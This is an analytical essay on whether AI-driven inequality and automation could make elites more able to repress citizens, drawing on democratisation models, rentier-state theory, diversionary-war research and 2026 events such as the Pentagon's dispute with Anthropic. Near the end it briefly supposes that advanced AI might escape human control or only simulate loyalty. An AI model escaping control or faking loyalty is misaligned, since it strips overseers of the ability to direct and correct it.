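### When revolt pays

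In the model, a rich elite governs and poorer citizens have no vote. The elite receives a share *θ* of the country's income. The citizens can revolt and divide everything among themselves, but the fighting destroys a share *μ* of output. They get 1 − *θ* of the original income if they stay at home and 1 − *μ* if they revolt, so revolt pays when

*θ* > *μ*.

A hypothetical country has 100 people and a total income of $9 million. Ten of them form the elite and take half, which leaves each of the 90 citizens with $50,000. If a revolt would destroy 60% of output, the remaining $3.6 million would give each citizen only $40,000, so they have no reason to rebel. But if AI shifts income from wages to owners until the elite's share reaches 70%, each citizen is left with $30,000 and would be better off with the $40,000 from a revolt.

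The condition doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If AI also doubled the country's income, each citizen would have $60,000, more than before AI arrived, but a revolt would now bring $80,000. In this model, economic growth can prevent a revolt only if enough of it reaches the citizens.

Real people are probably more cautious than the model implies. It treats every dollar as equally valuable and leaves out the risk of being killed, so it overstates how tempting revolt is for someone who already lives comfortably. It also assumes that a revolt always succeeds and that only those who join it share the proceeds, which removes the problem of getting people to act together. Most of the unemployed men of Marienthal did nothing, although they had little to lose.

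### Concessions, repression or the vote

The elite would rather pay than lose everything. With a 70% share, it has to give each citizen another $10,000 to make revolt unattractive. That costs $900,000, or a seventh of its $6.3 million, ignoring the economic waste that taxes cause.

But citizens may not believe the payments will continue once the danger of unrest has passed. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the elite will pay, the elite must promise them $20,000 each. If they think the chance is 10%, it must promise $100,000 each, or $9 million in total, which is more than it has. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers extend the vote in such cases because citizens can then set taxes themselves, even after the unrest ends.

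Citizens' power to threaten the state usually doesn't last. Striking oil workers and managers severely disrupted Venezuela's economy for two months from December 2002, but the strike also hurt their own families. Many countries became democratic just after wars, when citizens in the army had great power, but they lost that power when the government demobilised them.

Repression is the alternative. It costs everyone a share *κ* of their income, for instance because soldiers close roads and businesses. If *κ* is 10%, the elite in the example loses $630,000 and prefers repression to the $900,000 transfer. If *κ* is 20%, it loses $1.26 million and prefers to pay. Ignoring the waste from taxes, repression is cheaper than a transfer when

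*κ* < 1 − *μ*/*θ*,

which is about 14% in this case. If the elite's share rose to 90%, the limit would rise to 33%. Greater inequality therefore gives citizens more reason to revolt and gives the elite more reason to stop them by force.

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy is most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality. They think Singapore has seen little pressure for democracy partly because its inequality is low. In El Salvador and in South Africa under apartheid, inequality was so high that elites chose decades of repression. In a separate paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens may take small concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more, which pushes rulers towards either repression or full democracy.

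Historical evidence gives the theory some support. A study of Europe by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that governments extended the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) dates this pattern to 1820–1938. The Reform Act of 1832, passed after the Swing riots, is a partial example. But Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, lists other explanations, such as elites wanting to reduce costly political patronage, and says much work remains.

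Governments can also repress unrest and make concessions at the same time. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party that was competing for workers' support. A government facing job losses from AI might pay displaced workers an income and watch their organisers closely.

### What AI would change

In a democracy, citizens already have the vote, so the danger is that an elite will try to take it away or make it meaningless. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is more likely when inequality is high, because voters then want more redistribution and the elite has more to lose.

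AI could increase the elite's share of income. Workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If machines did most of the work, much of that money would go to whoever owned the machines. But the people who own AI need not be the people who govern. A president who needs votes may gain more from taxing a few AI billionaires than from protecting them.

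AI could also make repression cheaper and more reliable by reducing the number of people it requires. In June 1989 China's Communist Party used tanks to crush the movement in Tiananmen Square, but in Romania that December the army changed sides and left Nicolae Ceaușescu with only his secret police. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to clear a capital has to worry about whether they will obey. If 100 drone operators could do the job, he could pick the most loyal. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition after protests later hired fewer people, which is an early and much milder version of the same change.

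Strikers would lose power as well, because a walkout does little damage if software can do the work. But an automated economy might depend heavily on small groups such as power-station engineers and data centre technicians. A strike by them could stop far more of the economy than a strike by a similar number of clerks could today. Until robots can do their jobs, AI may concentrate workers' leverage in these groups rather than eliminate it.

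AI could raise or lower *μ*, the share of output that a revolt destroys. If fighting wrecked the data centres or the power supply, an economy that ran on AI might lose almost all its output, which would discourage revolt. If the machines kept running, citizens would have more to gain from revolting.

### Governments that need fewer people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could turn ordinary countries into something like rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, because they make workers more productive. If its money came from AI instead, spending on people would earn it much less. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still takes some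 people to extract.

Governments' sources of revenue offer a useful test of this argument. Drago and Laine report that in 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is far from relying on corporate taxes to that extent, since taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls still supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

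Even oil states differ widely in how they treat people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had the same ruler from the 1970s on. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise partly because oil-rich rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, including Oman's, built welfare states to calm the public.

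That explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but Drago and Laine doubt that it offers much hope. Rulers could withdraw the benefits once the threat had passed, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones might prevent the threat from arising. Drago and Laine think a country would probably have to be a democracy already for its citizens to share in the benefits. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its citizens now own a fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

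*The Intelligence Curse* also uses the shift from bronze to iron to argue that technology can change who holds power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was cheap enough to arm large infantry armies, and power became less concentrated. Frontier AI looks more like bronze while only a few companies can afford to build it. If cheap models could do almost everything the best ones can, AI would look more like iron.

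Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans to seize power. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Officials can interpret a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers can refuse to fire. As ministries replace staff with AI to save money and keep up with other countries, fewer people would be able to resist orders in these ways.

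In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, citizens might not notice much wrong. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write laws that few people understand. Protest loses its force because the state can predict it and needs little cooperation from the protesters. In the worse version, the state treats people mainly as a nuisance to manage. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

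### Objections to the argument

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that if AI displaced workers on a large scale, most voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and politicians would compete to provide it. They argue that large payments would also keep ordinary people important as customers, so companies would still have to make what they wanted.

Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil is mistaken. The theory of rentier states applies when a government owns a resource and sells it abroad using few workers. If AI were privately owned, its owners would have to cooperate with the government and hand over part of their profits. If many people owned AI, the government would depend on many citizens, much as it does now. If one company owned everything, voters could easily support taking its wealth, because they would vastly outnumber its shareholders.

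Goldstein and Salib's reply is strong as long as elections are fair. It is weaker if someone tries to cancel an election, because the outcome then depends on whether soldiers, officials and workers obey. A shareholder in an AI company could withhold taxes, but an unemployed citizen with no shares would have nothing to withhold. The reply therefore works best if people win a secure income or a share of ownership before they lose their bargaining power. The model of democratisation suggests the same strategy, because in it citizens do better by turning temporary power into lasting rights than by accepting a single payment.

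The threat of revolt might not disappear, either. Goldstein and Salib point out that new technology can also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, which would give rulers more to fear. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because software can only simulate loyalty and may act unpredictably. A ruler who replaced soldiers of uncertain loyalty with unreliable machines might gain little. Kulveit and colleagues' account of AI's appeal to rulers assumes that governments can control it, so part of this disagreement is about how well engineers will solve the problem of controlling AI.

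In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, and thinks their reaction could change or even reverse society's course. The votes against data centres in 2026 support this, because opponents organised while they still had jobs and could vote. They also won real concessions, though mostly on land and electricity rather than on how governments may use AI.

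Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* doubt the usual account of how oil wealth affects governments, and one thinks that AI capable of running a whole economy would escape human control before mass unemployment became the main problem. If that is right, the situation these arguments describe might never arise. The arguments are predictions based on incentives and comparisons, and no country has yet replaced enough of its workers or soldiers with AI to test them.

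### Looking for an enemy abroad

A threatened government might also militarise AI by turning public attention to a foreign enemy. According to the theory of diversionary war, leaders in trouble at home start or escalate conflicts abroad to win back support. They may hope for a surge of patriotism, a chance to look competent, or an excuse to call their critics traitors. Some may be gambling. If a president has a 10% chance of staying in office, and winning a war would keep him there, then going to war with a 30% chance of victory triples his chance of staying, even though his country will probably lose.

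The usual example of unrest leading a government to war is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three days after trade unions led a large protest against the military junta. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Britain retook the islands in June and the junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days. But the junta had started planning the invasion months before the protest. The political scientist Taylor Fravel re-examined the case in 2010 and found little support for the idea that unrest caused the war.

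Larger studies have produced conflicting results. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job found in 1986 that domestic politics influenced American presidents' use of force more than events abroad did. Ten years later, James Meernik and Peter Waterman found little sign of such a link. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis studied 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found no consistent connection between leaders' political weakness and international disputes.

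Research on economic trouble is more directly relevant to job losses. Benjamin Fordham (1998) found that Republican presidents were more likely to use force when unemployment was high, while Democrats were more likely to do so when inflation was high. John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir (2006) found that slow growth made democracies more likely to start a deadly dispute but had no such effect on autocracies. But growth was rarely low enough to cancel out democracies' usual reluctance to fight each other.

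Other studies suggest that weak leaders avoid conflict abroad. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when the government felt insecure at home and wanted its neighbours' help.

One reason for the mixed results may be that foreign governments avoid provoking a leader who would benefit from a conflict. The leader then has fewer opportunities to start one, so the motive doesn't show up in the data. Leaders in political trouble may also choose easier targets. Tir and Michael Jasinski found in 2008 that some used force against ethnic minorities in their own countries.

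This research gives only weak grounds for expecting mass unemployment to lead to war. A leader could get some of the political benefits of war more safely by declaring an AI race with a rival and putting the leading companies under military direction. Unrest could plausibly lead to militarised AI development in this way, but none of these studies tested whether leaders use technology programmes as a distraction.

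### Militarisation without unrest

Governments have strong reasons to militarise AI even when their citizens are content. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily disarm all its rivals. The doctrine's supporters expect AI to speed up both AI research and the invention of weapons, so that even a small lead would keep growing. Anyone who believes this would want military control of frontier AI whatever the unemployment rate. Amadori and colleagues add that a country could win such a race and still be unable to keep order at home.

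The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent case of military pressure on a frontier AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

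The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

American unemployment was low throughout, so neither decision was a response to mass job loss. Both mainly concern how the armed forces use AI, though the designation also punishes a developer for setting conditions. Because militarisation can proceed quite far for other reasons, any later effect of unrest will be hard to measure. If unemployment reached 10% in 2029 and the Pentagon took control of an AI company that year, rivalry with China might explain the takeover just as well.

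Increased government spending on AI would be better evidence that unrest was the cause if the purpose of the spending changed too. A disproportionate share of the new money would probably go to police and domestic intelligence agencies, and officials would probably ask for tools that track organisers or predict protests. Even then, the effect on frontier AI might be small, because police can already do much of this with cheaper systems.

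### Troops, terrorism law and protected infrastructure

No government is clearly known to have sent troops against opponents of AI or used terrorism law against peaceful ones. American prosecutors have charged a man over the attack on Sam Altman's home, but any government would prosecute such an alleged attack. The campaigns against data centres have mostly taken place in council meetings, courts and elections, which give governments little reason to use troops.

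Governments have laws they could use if that changed. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, mainly to help them recover from cyberattacks and power cuts. After the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016, several American states increased penalties for trespassing on or damaging important infrastructure. Oklahoma's 2017 law allows up to ten years in prison for damage, and fines of up to $1 million for organisations that conspire with offenders. Legislators could extend similar rules to data centres without mentioning AI.

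Courts have already applied terrorism provisions to people who damaged infrastructure without hurting anyone. Jessica Reznicek, who sabotaged the Dakota Access Pipeline, was sentenced to eight years in prison in 2021 after the judge applied a terrorism enhancement. Someone who burned equipment at an empty data centre building site could face similar treatment.

Harsh measures against a few saboteurs might also frighten peaceful campaigners, who could not be sure the government would leave them alone. The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating opposition to AI as a security problem could deepen the grievances behind it.

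### Courts, companies and promises of human control

American courts have ruled both for and against the government. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a second designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A month later, the appeals court sided with the government. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If that reasoning survives, the government could punish a company for having the power to refuse a military use of its AI.

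Judges may be more willing to stop a government from putting soldiers on the streets. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area, where people had been protesting against immigration raids. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that an American president can't always use troops as he likes. But those protests were far from threatening the government. Judges often give the executive more freedom in an emergency, and mass unrest would look much more like one.

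A company's refusal can delay a military project without ending it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Other contractors continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its general pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Refusal would be more effective if every frontier developer set the same conditions, but each has a commercial reason to accept a contract that a rival has turned down.

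Staff have some leverage because frontier AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Like soldiers, researchers have leverage only while their employer needs them. If AI took over most AI research, a government could run a military AI programme with fewer people who might object.

Political leaders have also promised to keep AI under human control. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account of the talks called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement,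 according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks could reveal some misuse if governments opened their military and police systems to inspection.

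These promises address machines that act without human approval, which is a danger in war. They offer little protection against a government that deliberately uses AI against its own citizens. If a police chief asked an AI system to list the organisers of a protest, then checked the list and personally ordered each arrest, the AI would still be under human control.
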